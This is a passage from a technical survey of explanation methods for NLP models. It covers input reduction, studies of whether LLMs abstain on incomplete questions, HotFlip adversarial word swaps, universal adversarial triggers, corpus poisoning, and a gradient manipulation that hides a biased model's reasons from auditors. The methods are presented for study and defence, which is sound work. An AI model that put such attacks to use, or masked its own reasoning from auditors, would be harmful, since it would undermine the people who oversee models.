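### Training the model to be unsure

If overconfidence is the cause, training the model to be unsure about the fragments should help. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on all the training examples and collected the shortest fragments into a set $\tilde{X}$. They then trained the models further to maximise

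$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x} \in \tilde{X}} \mathbb{H}\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers to ordinary examples, and the second rewards high entropy on the fragments. Entropy, $\mathbb{H}(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. With three labels, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while an even split has the maximum of 1.10. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. It was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

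| | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy before | 77.41 | 85.71 | 61.61 |
| Model accuracy after | 78.03 | 85.72 | 61.54 |
| Mean words left before | 2.27 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Mean words left after | 4.97 | 2.20 | 2.87 |

The models kept their accuracy on ordinary examples, and reduction now stopped sooner. The Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52, instead of to "did". People's F1 score on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, and their accuracy on the picture questions rose from 40.60% to 51.85%. They improved less on sentence pairs, and their accuracy on the neutral pairs fell slightly, from 52.66% to 50.50%.

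Some of this improvement was to be expected. The training penalised confidence on very short inputs, so reduction was likely to stop earlier, and people can do more with five words of a question than with two. The preference test is better evidence because both versions had the same length. On SQuAD, people chose the reduced version over the random one 62.75% of the time, up from 53.70%. Feng and colleagues also tried the same training with randomly shortened inputs. This improved neither accuracy nor the length of the reduced inputs, so the benefit came specifically from training on fragments that the model had been confident about.

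### Do other networks react to the same fragments?

A fragment that works because of an accident in one network should not work in another. Feng and colleagues took 50 reduced SNLI inputs for each of the three labels, produced with BIMPM, and gave them to a network with a different design, the Decomposable Attention Model. It made the same prediction as BIMPM 81.3% of the time, whereas always giving the same label would have matched only a third of the predictions.

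The fragments must therefore contain something that both networks had learned to use. This could be a pattern in the data, since the second sentences in SNLI contain clues that allow a model to guess the label without the first sentence. If so, the fragments describe what the networks learned, and the fault lies at least partly in the data. Feng and colleagues mention these clues but mainly blame poor estimates of uncertainty. The transfer result alone can't show which explanation is right, because both networks were trained on the same kind of data and might share their overconfidence.

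In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) tested these explanations more directly by repeating the reduction with BERT and XLNet, language models pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained to answer questions. Earlier work had found such models better at recognising unfamiliar inputs and at matching confidence to accuracy. SQuAD questions still shrank from an average of 11.54 words to 2.32 with BERT and 2.65 with XLNet. In 85% of cases, BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question.

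Training BERT again from a different random starting point produced similar fragments, with a word overlap of 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for randomly shortened questions. Fragments also worked across datasets. When a model answered fragments produced by a model trained on a different dataset, its score was on average 46.6% of the way from its score on random fragments to its score on full questions. Clues peculiar to one dataset would be unlikely to carry over so well. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the fragments may contain useful signals that people cannot recognise.

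People also did somewhat better with BERT's fragments than with random ones, with F1 scores of 41.6 and 26.5 respectively. This gives some support to the idea that reduction keeps useful words.

Longpre and colleagues then penalised confidence on the fragments, much as Feng and colleagues had done. Human F1 on BERT's fragments rose to 60.7, but the models lost an average of 2.7 points on questions from other datasets. On questions with misleading sentences added to the passage, they lost an average of 0.6 points, although the model trained on SQuAD gained 3.1. If confidence on fragments were a symptom of generally poor understanding, removing it should have helped with unfamiliar questions. But neither test measured whether the models became better at recognising unanswerable questions, the fault the penalty was meant to correct.

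### Is a broken input evidence about an ordinary one?

The dispute is about what we can infer from the final fragment. DrQA selects "Colorado Springs experiments" when the question is just "did", but that doesn't mean the word "did" was why it selected that answer for the full question.

A simple model for the football passage could answer "San Jose State" if the question contains "Panthers" and "Stanford University" otherwise. It would get the questions about both teams right. But deleting "Broncos" would not change its answer, and reduction could go on to delete every other word, because the model also answers "Stanford University" to an empty question. Someone who looked only at the reduction might wrongly conclude that the model ignores team names. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the full question would change the answer and reveal the mistake, using only an ordinary question.

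The reduction still shows that "Broncos" is not necessary for the answer and that the model has a default, which matters if users sometimes leave out the team's name. Real models have defaults too. Longpre and colleagues report that the most common fragment on SQuAD was the empty string, at 40%. In those cases the passage alone was enough to produce the answer. The same caution applies to "did". Only the question shrank, so the full sufficient input was the intact passage together with "did".

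#### Overinterpretation in images

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, defend drawing conclusions about models from fragments, although they too regard the result as a fault. They use "overinterpretation" to describe cases where a model finds strong evidence for a label in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They used the masking procedure from SIS to keep only 5% of the pixels in small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. A ResNet18 network classified 94.8% of these reduced images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full images. Four people averaged 19.2% on the reduced images, and guessing would have given 10%.

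Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the remnants alone to test whether the remaining pixels contained real information. The new ResNet18 networks reached 95.0% accuracy on remnants of test images, but only 51.3% when the 5% of pixels were chosen at random. They conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns and don't just reflect a trained network's misplaced confidence. They argue that if a model relies on such patterns, a faithful explanation should look like nonsense, and a method that favours sensible-looking explanations would mislead people.

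The retraining result doesn't prove that the surviving pixels contain real patterns, because they were selected to support the prediction of a network that had seen the whole image. Their positions could therefore pass that prediction on to a new network, even if the pixels themselves meant little. This would explain why the new networks' accuracy was very close to the original's, but real patterns could also explain it. Even if the patterns are real and a network can use them, it may not have relied on them when it saw the full image.

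The networks' mistakes provide a better link to ordinary inputs. Images that a network misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets than images it classified correctly, at every confidence threshold. One would expect the reverse, because the networks were less confident about the misclassified images and so should have needed more pixels to reach the same threshold. Subset size is therefore related to performance on unmasked images.

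The remnants transferred poorly between networks, unlike the SNLI fragments. Another ResNet18, trained the same way from a different starting point, classified only 25.8% of the first network's remnants correctly. This may be because a short sentence has few subsets of one or two words, while an image has a vast number of pixel subsets that might be enough for classification.

#### Does deletion create the effect?

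The usual objection to deletion and masking is that they also make the text unfamiliar to the model. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this objection is too weak. When a particular trained model's confidence changes, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the change. Asking what the model would have done if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained differently.

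Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on an input unlike anything in the data, the output depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. Suppose someone trains a model to judge the sentiment of single words, and then explains each judgement by replacing the word with a mask symbol that the model never saw in training. Each importance score compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask. The output for the mask is largely arbitrary, so every score is partly arbitrary too.

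Longpre and colleagues compared training runs and found that the fragments overlapped by 57.1%. This is far above chance, so the fragments largely reflect the data or the design of the model. But a substantial part of a typical fragment changes when only the random starting point changes.

Hase and colleagues propose making the altered inputs familiar to the model by adding, for every training example, a copy with most of its words removed and the same correct label. This teaches the model to make its best guess about fragments, which is almost the opposite of Feng and colleagues' remedy of teaching it to be unsure about them. The added training examples lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets but made the models much more accurate when words were missing.

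Training on incomplete inputs also changed how easy it was to find sufficient words. Hase and colleagues searched for the words that best preserved a BERT model's confidence, keeping between 5% and 50% of the text. On SNLI, a random search found words that raised the ordinary model's confidence by an average of 1.5 points. For the model trained on incomplete inputs, even the best words it found lowered confidence by 15.4 points. Much of the apparent sufficiency on SNLI therefore came from the ordinary model's unfamiliarity with incomplete text. The scores changed little on the other datasets, so the objection is much stronger for some tasks than for others.

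How the words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and measured how much accuracy the models lost, treating a larger loss as a sign of a stranger input. Replacing the words with a mask symbol, or blocking the model's attention to them, usually reduced accuracy the least. Plain deletion, which input reduction uses, was up to 4.7 points worse. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising if strangeness alone causes the loss, because the filled-in text should look the most natural. The new words may have changed the meaning.

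Neither kind of retraining can fix an explanation of a model already in use, because retraining changes the model. For such a model, the early deletions are the most informative, since the text still resembles a normal question. The final fragment, such as the "in downtown" that Wallace and colleagues found, is better treated as a clue to test on complete sentences.

### Do current language models still answer when words are missing?

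Unlike DrQA, a chatbot can ask what the user meant. Recent tests show that chatbots often don't, although none of the tests below uses input reduction.

The closest study is *CAVEWOMAN*, by Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026). They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions shortened in three stages. They first removed small words such as "the" and "of", then everything except nouns, verbs and numbers, and finally the verbs too. Accuracy fell as the questions shrank, to single digits in the worst cases. After the first cut, GPT-5.4's replies grew by an average of 18 tokens. So these models do not keep giving the right answer to any fragment of a question. But the researchers chose words by part of speech, whereas input reduction removes only words whose deletion leaves the answer unchanged. They also allowed shorter replies at the stricter levels, which may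 explain part of the fall in accuracy.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, leaving fluent questions without the facts needed to answer them. They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on these and other unanswerable questions. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% less likely to abstain, on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

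van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, returned to SQuAD with GPT-4o-mini, but shortened the passage and kept the question. He asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. On 148 questions that the model could answer only with the passage, accuracy without it was 0.05, but confidence was still 0.52. The low accuracy is partly a result of how he selected the questions. The confidence is more telling, because it means that the model gave the same answer about half the time, usually a wrong one.

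Answering an incomplete input is not always a mistake. For 54 of van Buuren's 400 passages, the model gave the correct answer every time without seeing the passage, evidently from memory. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer choices from multiple-choice tests. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on school science questions. The models' written reasoning often included a guess at the missing question. That guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the final answer was correct, compared with 9% when it was wrong. This looks more like sensible inference than like a response to the single word "did", although written reasoning does not prove how a model reached its answer.

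Whether a model admits that something is missing also depends on what people ask it to do. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 and found that most could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it. When asked to answer the same questions, they nearly always answered, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), when Claude Haiku 4.5's reference material did not cover part of a question, the model made unsupported claims about that part 71% of the time. Adding one sentence that told it to stay within the material reduced this to zero.

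Newer models are better at rejecting fluent nonsense. Arena reports that the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models were far better than their competitors at objecting to the questions in BullshitBench, a benchmark that tested more than 80 models on 100 questions with meaningless premises. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models accepted such questions at least half the time until the second half of 2025, when Claude models began to object to more than 70% of them. GPT-5.5's chat version objected clearly to 34 questions and partially to 39, according to petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* (May 2026). These questions are complete sentences, so a model that rejects them might still answer a question cut down to one word.

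## HotFlip: finding the word swap that changes the output

In the football example, deleting words had hidden the model's use of team names, but replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" revealed it. Someone had to think of that replacement, whereas HotFlip searches for swaps automatically, using the gradient to estimate how much each one would increase the model's loss. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) designed HotFlip to attack classifiers that read text one character at a time. Researchers later applied it mainly to words, and some began to treat the swaps as explanations.

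### Estimating the effect of a swap

HotFlip represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one place for every token in the vocabulary. The token's own place holds a 1 and every other place holds a 0. If the vocabulary were "great", "fun", "dull", "awful" and "Tuesday", then "great" would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and "Tuesday" would be (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Swapping "great" for "Tuesday" means adding (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1) to the vector for "great".

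Multiplying a one-hot vector by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding, so the backward pass can continue through the embedding to the one-hot vector. It produces a slope for every place in that vector, including the places of words that are not in the text. Write $J(x, y)$ for the loss on text $x$ with label $y$, and $x_i^{(b)}$ for the place of token $b$ at position $i$. The estimated effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is the difference between two slopes:

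$$J(x_{i:\,a \to b},\, y) - J(x, y) \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

HotFlip picks the position and replacement with the largest difference. One forward and one backward pass give all the slopes, so comparing the swaps takes only simple arithmetic. An attacker sets $y$ to the correct label, because the aim is to make the model err. When the aim is to explain an output, $y$ should be the label the model predicted.

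In the toy model, the loss for the label "positive" is $-\log p$, and the slope for each word is its weight times $-(1-p)$. For the review "A great cast, a dull plot, but great fun", $1-p$ is 0.076, so the slope is −0.114 for "great" and 0.228 for "Tuesday". The estimated effect of the swap is the difference, 0.341.

| Swap | Estimated rise in loss | True rise in loss | New probability of "positive" |
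|---|---|---|---|
| great → Tuesday | 0.341 | 2.048 | 0.119 |
| great → awful | 0.303 | 1.623 | 0.182 |
| fun → Tuesday | 0.303 | 1.623 | 0.182 |
| cast → Tuesday | 0.228 | 0.895 | 0.378 |
| dull → Tuesday | 0.152 | 0.395 | 0.622 |

The estimates are much too small, because the loss rises more steeply as confidence falls, but they rank the swaps correctly. HotFlip replaces "great" with "Tuesday", which exposes the accidental weight on "Tuesday". A person asked to turn this into a negative review would probably write "awful" instead. That swap also changes the output, but it shows only that the model treats "awful" as negative.

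### Searching for several swaps

When one swap is not enough, HotFlip adds more with a beam search. After each swap it recomputes the gradient on the changed text and adds the new estimate to a running total. It keeps the $b$ sequences of swaps with the highest totals. For up to $r$ swaps, this takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes.

An exhaustive search would run the model on every possible swap at every step. For a text of $L$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, that takes on the order of $brL|V|$ runs. With a beam width of $b = 10$, $r = 5$ swaps, a text of 20 words and a vocabulary of 10,000, HotFlip needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while the exhaustive search needs about ten million runs.

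The character version can also insert and delete letters. Inserting a letter pushes the rest of the word to the right, so HotFlip treats the insertion as a swap at that position and every later position in the word. Deleting a letter pulls the rest to the left, and HotFlip treats this as a series of swaps too. An operation made of $N$ swaps has a vector of length $\sqrt{2N}$, and HotFlip divides the estimate by that length so that operations don't score higher just because they contain more swaps.

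Madsen and colleagues point out that a search adding one change at a time can miss changes that work only in combination, such as a double negative. The "boring and disappointing" review poses the same problem, because replacing only one of those words does not look promising as a first step. A wider beam helps only if it keeps the first swap until the search tries the second.

### When the estimate is wrong

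HotFlip works well on the toy model because the model simply adds up the weights. Real networks contain many units that do nothing until their input passes a threshold. Suppose the toy model had such a unit, which lowered the score by 6 when the word "refund" appeared. While the unit is off, its slope is zero, so HotFlip would estimate the effect of "great" → "refund" at only 0.114, all of it from losing "great", and would rank the swap well below "Tuesday". The swap would actually reduce the probability of "positive" to 0.007.

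*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) measured how often this error occurs in a dense retriever, a search system that compares vector representations of queries and passages. The gradient's first choice was the best swap only 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The test replaced a random 30% of the tokens in each text with tokens chosen to raise the model's average loss per token.

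| Replacement tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None (original text) | 3.92 |
| Random | 8.52 |
| The gradient's first choice | 8.91 |
| The best of the gradient's top 100, found by running the model on each | 11.65 |

The tokens that the gradient ranked first raised the loss only a little more than random tokens did. This comparison slightly understates their effect, because the procedure left a token unchanged if the replacement did not raise the loss. Still, the gradient was clearly much better at producing a shortlist than at picking the best token from it. With a shortlist of 50, HotFlip raised the loss more than random replacement did in all six GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models that Chan and colleagues tested.

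Even when the estimate is poor, anyone can confirm a successful swap by running the model on the changed text. But the search may miss a stronger swap, and a failed search doesn't prove that no swap would change the output.

### The original experiments

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that sorted news stories into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They allowed HotFlip to change up to 10% of the characters, with a beam size of 10. To avoid changing the meaning, they accepted a change only if the resulting word was not in the vocabulary. In a story about the 100th birthday of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" alone switched the network's label from "world", with 57% confidence, to "science and technology", with 95%.

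HotFlip made the network at least 90% confident in the wrong topic on more than 90% of the stories. To reach 50% confidence, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. Crowd workers' median accuracy was only slightly lower on the changed stories (85.71%) than on the unchanged ones (87.49%).

The researchers also looked for the cause in how the network represented words. It built each word's representation from its letters, and changing one letter often moved that representation close to a different word's. After "local" became "loral", for example, the nearest word was "moral". The network treated the misspelling much like another word, where a person would recognise a typing error.

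Training on HotFlip's examples reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%, in a test that set no minimum confidence. It also reduced the error rate on ordinary stories from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on random character changes reduced the attack's success rate only to 95.63%.

Swapping whole words was harder, because a new word can easily change what a sentence means. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its output. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the two words to have similar embeddings, with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and to be the same part of speech. They also ruled out replacing very common words such as "the" and swapping one form of a word for another. With these limits, HotFlip changed the output for only 41 sentences, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. Each needed one or two swaps.

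One of the 41 was "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" made the classifier label this scathing sentence positive. This suggests that the classifier gave weight to praise regardless of what was being praised.

The rules excluded most swaps before HotFlip could try them, so the low success rate is not strong evidence that the classifier was reliable. In the toy model, the rules would forbid replacing "great" with "Tuesday" because the words are different parts of speech. Rules that keep an attack fair can hide the spurious cues that someone inspecting the model most wants to find.

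### What a swap explains

In AllenNLP Interpret, Wallace and colleagues present HotFlip as a way to answer a "sensitivity question" about how the prediction would change if certain words were different. They also add a targeted version, in which the user chooses the new output and HotFlip looks for swaps that produce it. They call this an "almost counterfactual question", and "almost" seems fair because nothing in the method keeps the edited text natural. With only two labels, the targeted version adds nothing, because any change of output leads to the other label. It is more useful for a model that fills in a missing word. AllenNLP's *hotflip* documentation gives "she" as an example of a target word.

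The tool's search is simpler than the original one. It picks the token with the largest gradient, finds the best replacement for it, and repeats this with other tokens until the prediction changes. This can take more swaps than necessary. In the toy model the gradient is equally large at every position, so the tool might start with "dull". Replacing that with "Tuesday" still leaves the output positive, at 0.622, so the tool needs a second swap. The number of swaps is therefore a poor measure of how stable a prediction is, unless the search was thorough.

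Wallace and colleagues give the example of the review "an interesting story about two lovers, I would recommend it to anyone!" Replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" changed the classifier's output from positive to negative. Either removing "anyone" or adding "inadequate" could have caused the change, so it doesn't show that the classifier had labelled the review positive because of "anyone". "Inadequate" is strongly negative and might have had the same effect in several other places.

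Replacing the original word with a neutral one separates the two effects. In the toy review, replacing one "great" with a zero-weight word leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.731, so losing "great" is not enough to change the output. The output changes when the replacement is "Tuesday". That swap exposes a real fault in the model, but it is a weak explanation of the original output because "Tuesday" was not in the review.

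Another problem Madsen and colleagues raise is that users cannot steer the search toward a question that interests them. The largest effect might come from replacing "unpredictable" with "unforeseeable", even if the user would learn more from seeing that the output changes when "women's chess club" becomes "men's chess club". Madsen and colleagues also knew of no study that had tested whether people find such examples useful as explanations.

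#### Models whose embeddings depend on context

HotFlip needs a fixed table of embeddings to choose replacements from. In models such as ELMo and BERT, a word's representation depends on the words around it, so the contextual layers provide no such table. Wallace and colleagues build one from the last layer that handles each word separately. For ELMo, they run every word in the training data through the part of the network that processes its characters, and store the results. The surrounding words still influence HotFlip's estimate of a swap's effect, because the gradient passes back through the contextual layers.

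Building this table takes time and memory, so AllenNLP limits it to 5,000 words by default. A spurious cue outside those words would go unnoticed.

#### Restricting swaps to the words the model used

*SparCAssist* (Zhang, Setty and Anand, 2022) limits which words can be swapped, to keep the swaps relevant. The tool, demonstrated on film reviews, first runs ExPred, a model that selects the words supporting a label and then predicts from those words alone. Only these words, known as the rationale, can change, unless the user chooses a different set. The tool uses the gradient to propose swaps, runs the model to choose among them, and stops when the prediction changes or after five replacements. It can also get replacements from a language model that fills in blanks, which tends to produce more natural text.

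This restriction would probably rule out swapping "anyone" in the earlier review, but it limits only which words HotFlip can replace. In the toy review, "great" would almost certainly belong to the rationale, so HotFlip could still replace it with "Tuesday".

The user then rates, from 1 to 5, how well the prediction for each edited text matches what they expected. If the original text is "I love this movie", a change to a negative output is sensible for "I hate this movie" but not for "I like this film". The tool subtracts each rating from 5 and averages the results to give a risk score, so ratings of 5, 4 and 1 would give a score of 1.67.

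This rating measures whether the model agrees with the user, although Zhang and colleagues call it "faithfulness". The score covers only edits that changed the prediction, so it does not estimate how often the model would fail on similar reviews. Zhang and colleagues do not determine how many edited texts a reliable score requires.

#### One word for a whole dataset

In the toy model, "Tuesday" is the best replacement in any review, because no other word has a lower weight. This suggests looking for such words across many inputs at once. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) averaged the gradient over batches of examples and searched for words that would push every example toward a chosen output.

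They tried this on the sentence pairs of SNLI, adding one word to the start of the second sentence. Adding "nobody" reduced the Decomposable Attention Model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.46% to 0.15%, and the model labelled 99.43% of them as contradictions. This may be because "nobody" had the strongest statistical association with the contradiction label of any word in the second sentences of the training data.

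"Nobody" can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, so some of those outputs may have been reasonable. In a further test that avoids this problem, the researchers used the data instead of the gradient to find words associated with contradiction, and added them in the same way. The word "tv" reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%, although it doesn't contradict anything. This is good evidence that the model had learned a shortcut from the data.

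Other results are harder to interpret. After the researchers excluded sentiment words, the best three-word addition for making positive film reviews look negative was "zoning tapping fiennes". This phrase cut a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, but it doesn't suggest a rule that a developer could recognise.

### Access to the model's weights

HotFlip requires gradients, and computing them normally requires access to the model's weights. *Components and Features*, the guide to LIT, a Google tool for inspecting models, lists HotFlip as a counterfactual generator, as does *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024). LIT also offers Ablation Flip, which drops words until the prediction changes and needs neither gradients nor embeddings. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's website could use such a method,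 or find swaps on an open model and try them on the closed one. Su and colleagues note that later attacks on chat models also build on HotFlip's estimate.

The result may be untrustworthy even when the weights are available, because a developer can tamper with the gradients. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) combined a BERT classifier with a second network that had almost no effect on the output but produced large gradients on stop words, such as "the" and "of". For sentiment, the combined model matched the original's predictions 99% of the time.

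On the original classifier, HotFlip changed the output for 31.7% of sentences with a single swap. On the combined model, it tried to replace the stop words first, and Wang and colleagues call it "nearly useless". Gradient-based input reduction also failed on the combined model, where stop words made up 61.5% of the words it kept, compared with 21.7% on the original. A company could use a combined model like this to hide a biased model's reasons from an auditor. Methods that only run the model and compare its outputs are not vulnerable to this, so an auditor could check HotFlip's findings by testing a sample of other swaps directly.

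## The view that only readable counterfactuals explain

Supporters of readable counterfactuals want an explanation to answer a question that a person might have. Replacing "great" with "Tuesday" reveals a real fault in the toy model, but nobody puzzled by its verdict on a film would ask how it handles "a Tuesday cast". Supporters usually cite Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research, which found that people who ask why something happened generally want to know why it happened instead of something else.

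Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, give the example of the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", whose answer is "drawer". The answer is not the bed because a pillow case on the bed is in use, and it is not the laundry hamper because the pillow cases in there are dirty. The explanation depends on the alternative, even though the answer is the same. An edit can reflect this because deleting "not" should change the answer to the bed, while replacing "clean" with "dirty" should change it to the hamper. A heatmap of the words that support "drawer" doesn't specify an alternative.

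People also tend to mention only one or two causes when they explain something, which is a reason to keep edits small. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to keep them natural, citing Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people prefer to imagine alternatives that could easily have happened.

Ross and colleagues also have a technical reason for requiring fluent edits. They want to avoid off-distribution inputs, and a fluent edit is less likely to change the output just because the text is strange.

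### Three standards for a counterfactual

McAleese and Keane, in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, write the task as an optimisation problem. Given a text $x$, a classifier $f$ and a different output $y'$, find the edited text $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two texts. They list three standards for the result. Validity means that the edit does change the output, sparsity means that it changes few words, and plausibility means that the new text is realistic and resembles the classifier's training data.

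The formula covers only validity and sparsity, not plausibility. In the toy review, replacing "great" with either "awful" or "Tuesday" changes one word and makes the output negative, so the two replacements score equally even though "awful" is more plausible.

Researchers measure validity by the flip rate, the share of edits that change the output. For sparsity they often use edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length. Plausibility is harder to measure, and the usual substitute is perplexity, which shows how predictable a language model such as GPT-2 finds the text. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_n$,

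$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, the language model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Text with lower perplexity is supposed to be more natural.

### MiCE: refilling gaps under a new label

MiCE, the method of Ross and colleagues, pairs the classifier it explains with a second model, the editor. The editor is T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. To train it, the researchers hide between 20% and 55% of the tokens in each training text, choosing those with the largest gradients for the label. They put the label in front of the text and train the editor to restore the hidden tokens, so it learns which words go with which label. If the labelled data is unavailable, the classifier's predictions can serve as the labels.

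To explain an output, MiCE puts a different label in front and lets the editor fill the gaps:

1. Choose the label to aim for. In the experiments this was the classifier's second choice.
2. Hide some share of the tokens, again those with the largest gradients, and have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. Run the classifier on each version. A binary search, with four levels between 0% and 55%, looks for a small share of hidden tokens that is still enough to change the output.
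4. If no version gets the new label, keep the three that came closest and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

One multiple-choice question asks how Ann and her children are going to Linda's home. In a letter, the writer promises to meet Ann "at the train station", and the classifier answers "by train". MiCE changes the letter so that the writer promises to meet Ann at "your home on foot", and the classifier then answers "on foot".

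Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews, newsgroup posts on six topics, and RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. The classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The fluency figure is the language-model loss on the edited text divided by the loss on the original, so 1 means the edit left the text as predictable as before.

| Task | Flip rate | Share of words changed | Fluency |
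|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17.3% | 0.981 |
| Newsgroup posts | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 |
| Reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 |

Without labels in either stage, MiCE still flipped the output for 99.4% of film reviews, but it had to change 36.9% of the words instead of 17.3%. The labels therefore help mainly by making the edits smaller. The flip rate is a poor test of the editor because almost any editor eventually succeeds with so many attempts.

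Even these edits are not strictly minimal, because part of an edit might have been enough. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the amount of computation the search takes. Each round after the first requires generating 180 texts and running the classifier 180 times, and editing a single film review takes about 15 seconds.

### CLOSS: scoring swaps in groups

CLOSS, which Pope and Fern (2021) describe in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, is closer to HotFlip because it only swaps tokens and combines the swaps with a beam search. HotFlip considers the whole vocabulary, but CLOSS takes its candidates from a masked language model, which is trained to predict missing words from their context. By default, CLOSS considers 30 candidates for each position.

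In the full version, CLOSS first adjusts the text's embeddings in small steps to push the classifier toward the other label, with a penalty for moving them far. The language model then turns the adjusted embeddings back into words, which yields candidate words that fit both the sentence and the new label. A simpler version, CLOSS-EO, skips the adjustment and gives the language model the original text.

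CLOSS next scores each swap by how much it helps in combination with others. It keeps only the positions with the strongest gradients, tries random groups of swaps there, and records how far each group $L$ moves the classifier's score toward the new label. Call this $V(L)$. The Shapley value of a swap $s$ is then estimated as

$$SV(s) = \operatorname{mean}_{L \text{ with } s} V(L) \; - \; \operatorname{mean}_{L \text{ without } s} V(L)$$

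This helps with reviews like "boring and disappointing", where no single swap changes the output. Suppose the candidates for "boring" are "gripping" and "tedious", those for "disappointing" are "moving" and "poor", and the classifier outputs "negative" if the review contains any negative word. Of the four possible pairs, only "gripping" with "moving" changes the output. Pairs with "gripping" average 1/2 and pairs without it average 0, so "gripping" scores 1/2 even though swapping it in alone doesn't change the output.

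On short film reviews with a BERT classifier, and with at most 15% of the tokens open to change, Pope and Fern found:

| Method | Failed to change the output | Tokens changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, tuned for this task | 4.5% | 4.2% | 129 |
| CLOSS | 4.1% | 2.8% | 98.9 |
| CLOSS-EO | 8.4% | 3.2% | 94.9 |
| CLOSS without Shapley values | 11.6% | 5.1% | 116 |

CLOSS was about as reliable as HotFlip and made fewer, more natural changes, but it needed more than twice as many classifier runs. Eight people also ranked edits of 100 reviews by grammar, with 1 as the best rank, and CLOSS averaged 1.54 while HotFlip averaged 2.50.

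### Polyjuice, FIZLE and CREST

Polyjuice separates writing the edits from choosing among them. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences to produce many variations of any sentence. A control code such as "negation", "insert" or "delete" sets the kind of change, and the user can mark where it should go. The user consults the classifier only afterwards, when selecting the variations that serve their purpose. Crowd workers judged that 78% of the edited film-review sentences were likely written by native speakers.

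Wu and colleagues also hold that an edit can be informative without changing the output. If "It is great for kids" becomes "It is great for no one" and the classifier still outputs "positive", the unchanged output reveals a fault. The optimisation formula would discard that edit as invalid.

Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, replaced the specially trained editor with a general chatbot. Their method, FIZLE, has two versions. In the "naive" version, the chatbot is given the text and the classifier's label and makes a minimal edit meant to change the label. In the "guided" version, the chatbot first lists the words it predicts to be likely causes of the label, then edits as few of them as possible. In both versions, the chatbot has to guess how the classifier behaves because it cannot run it.

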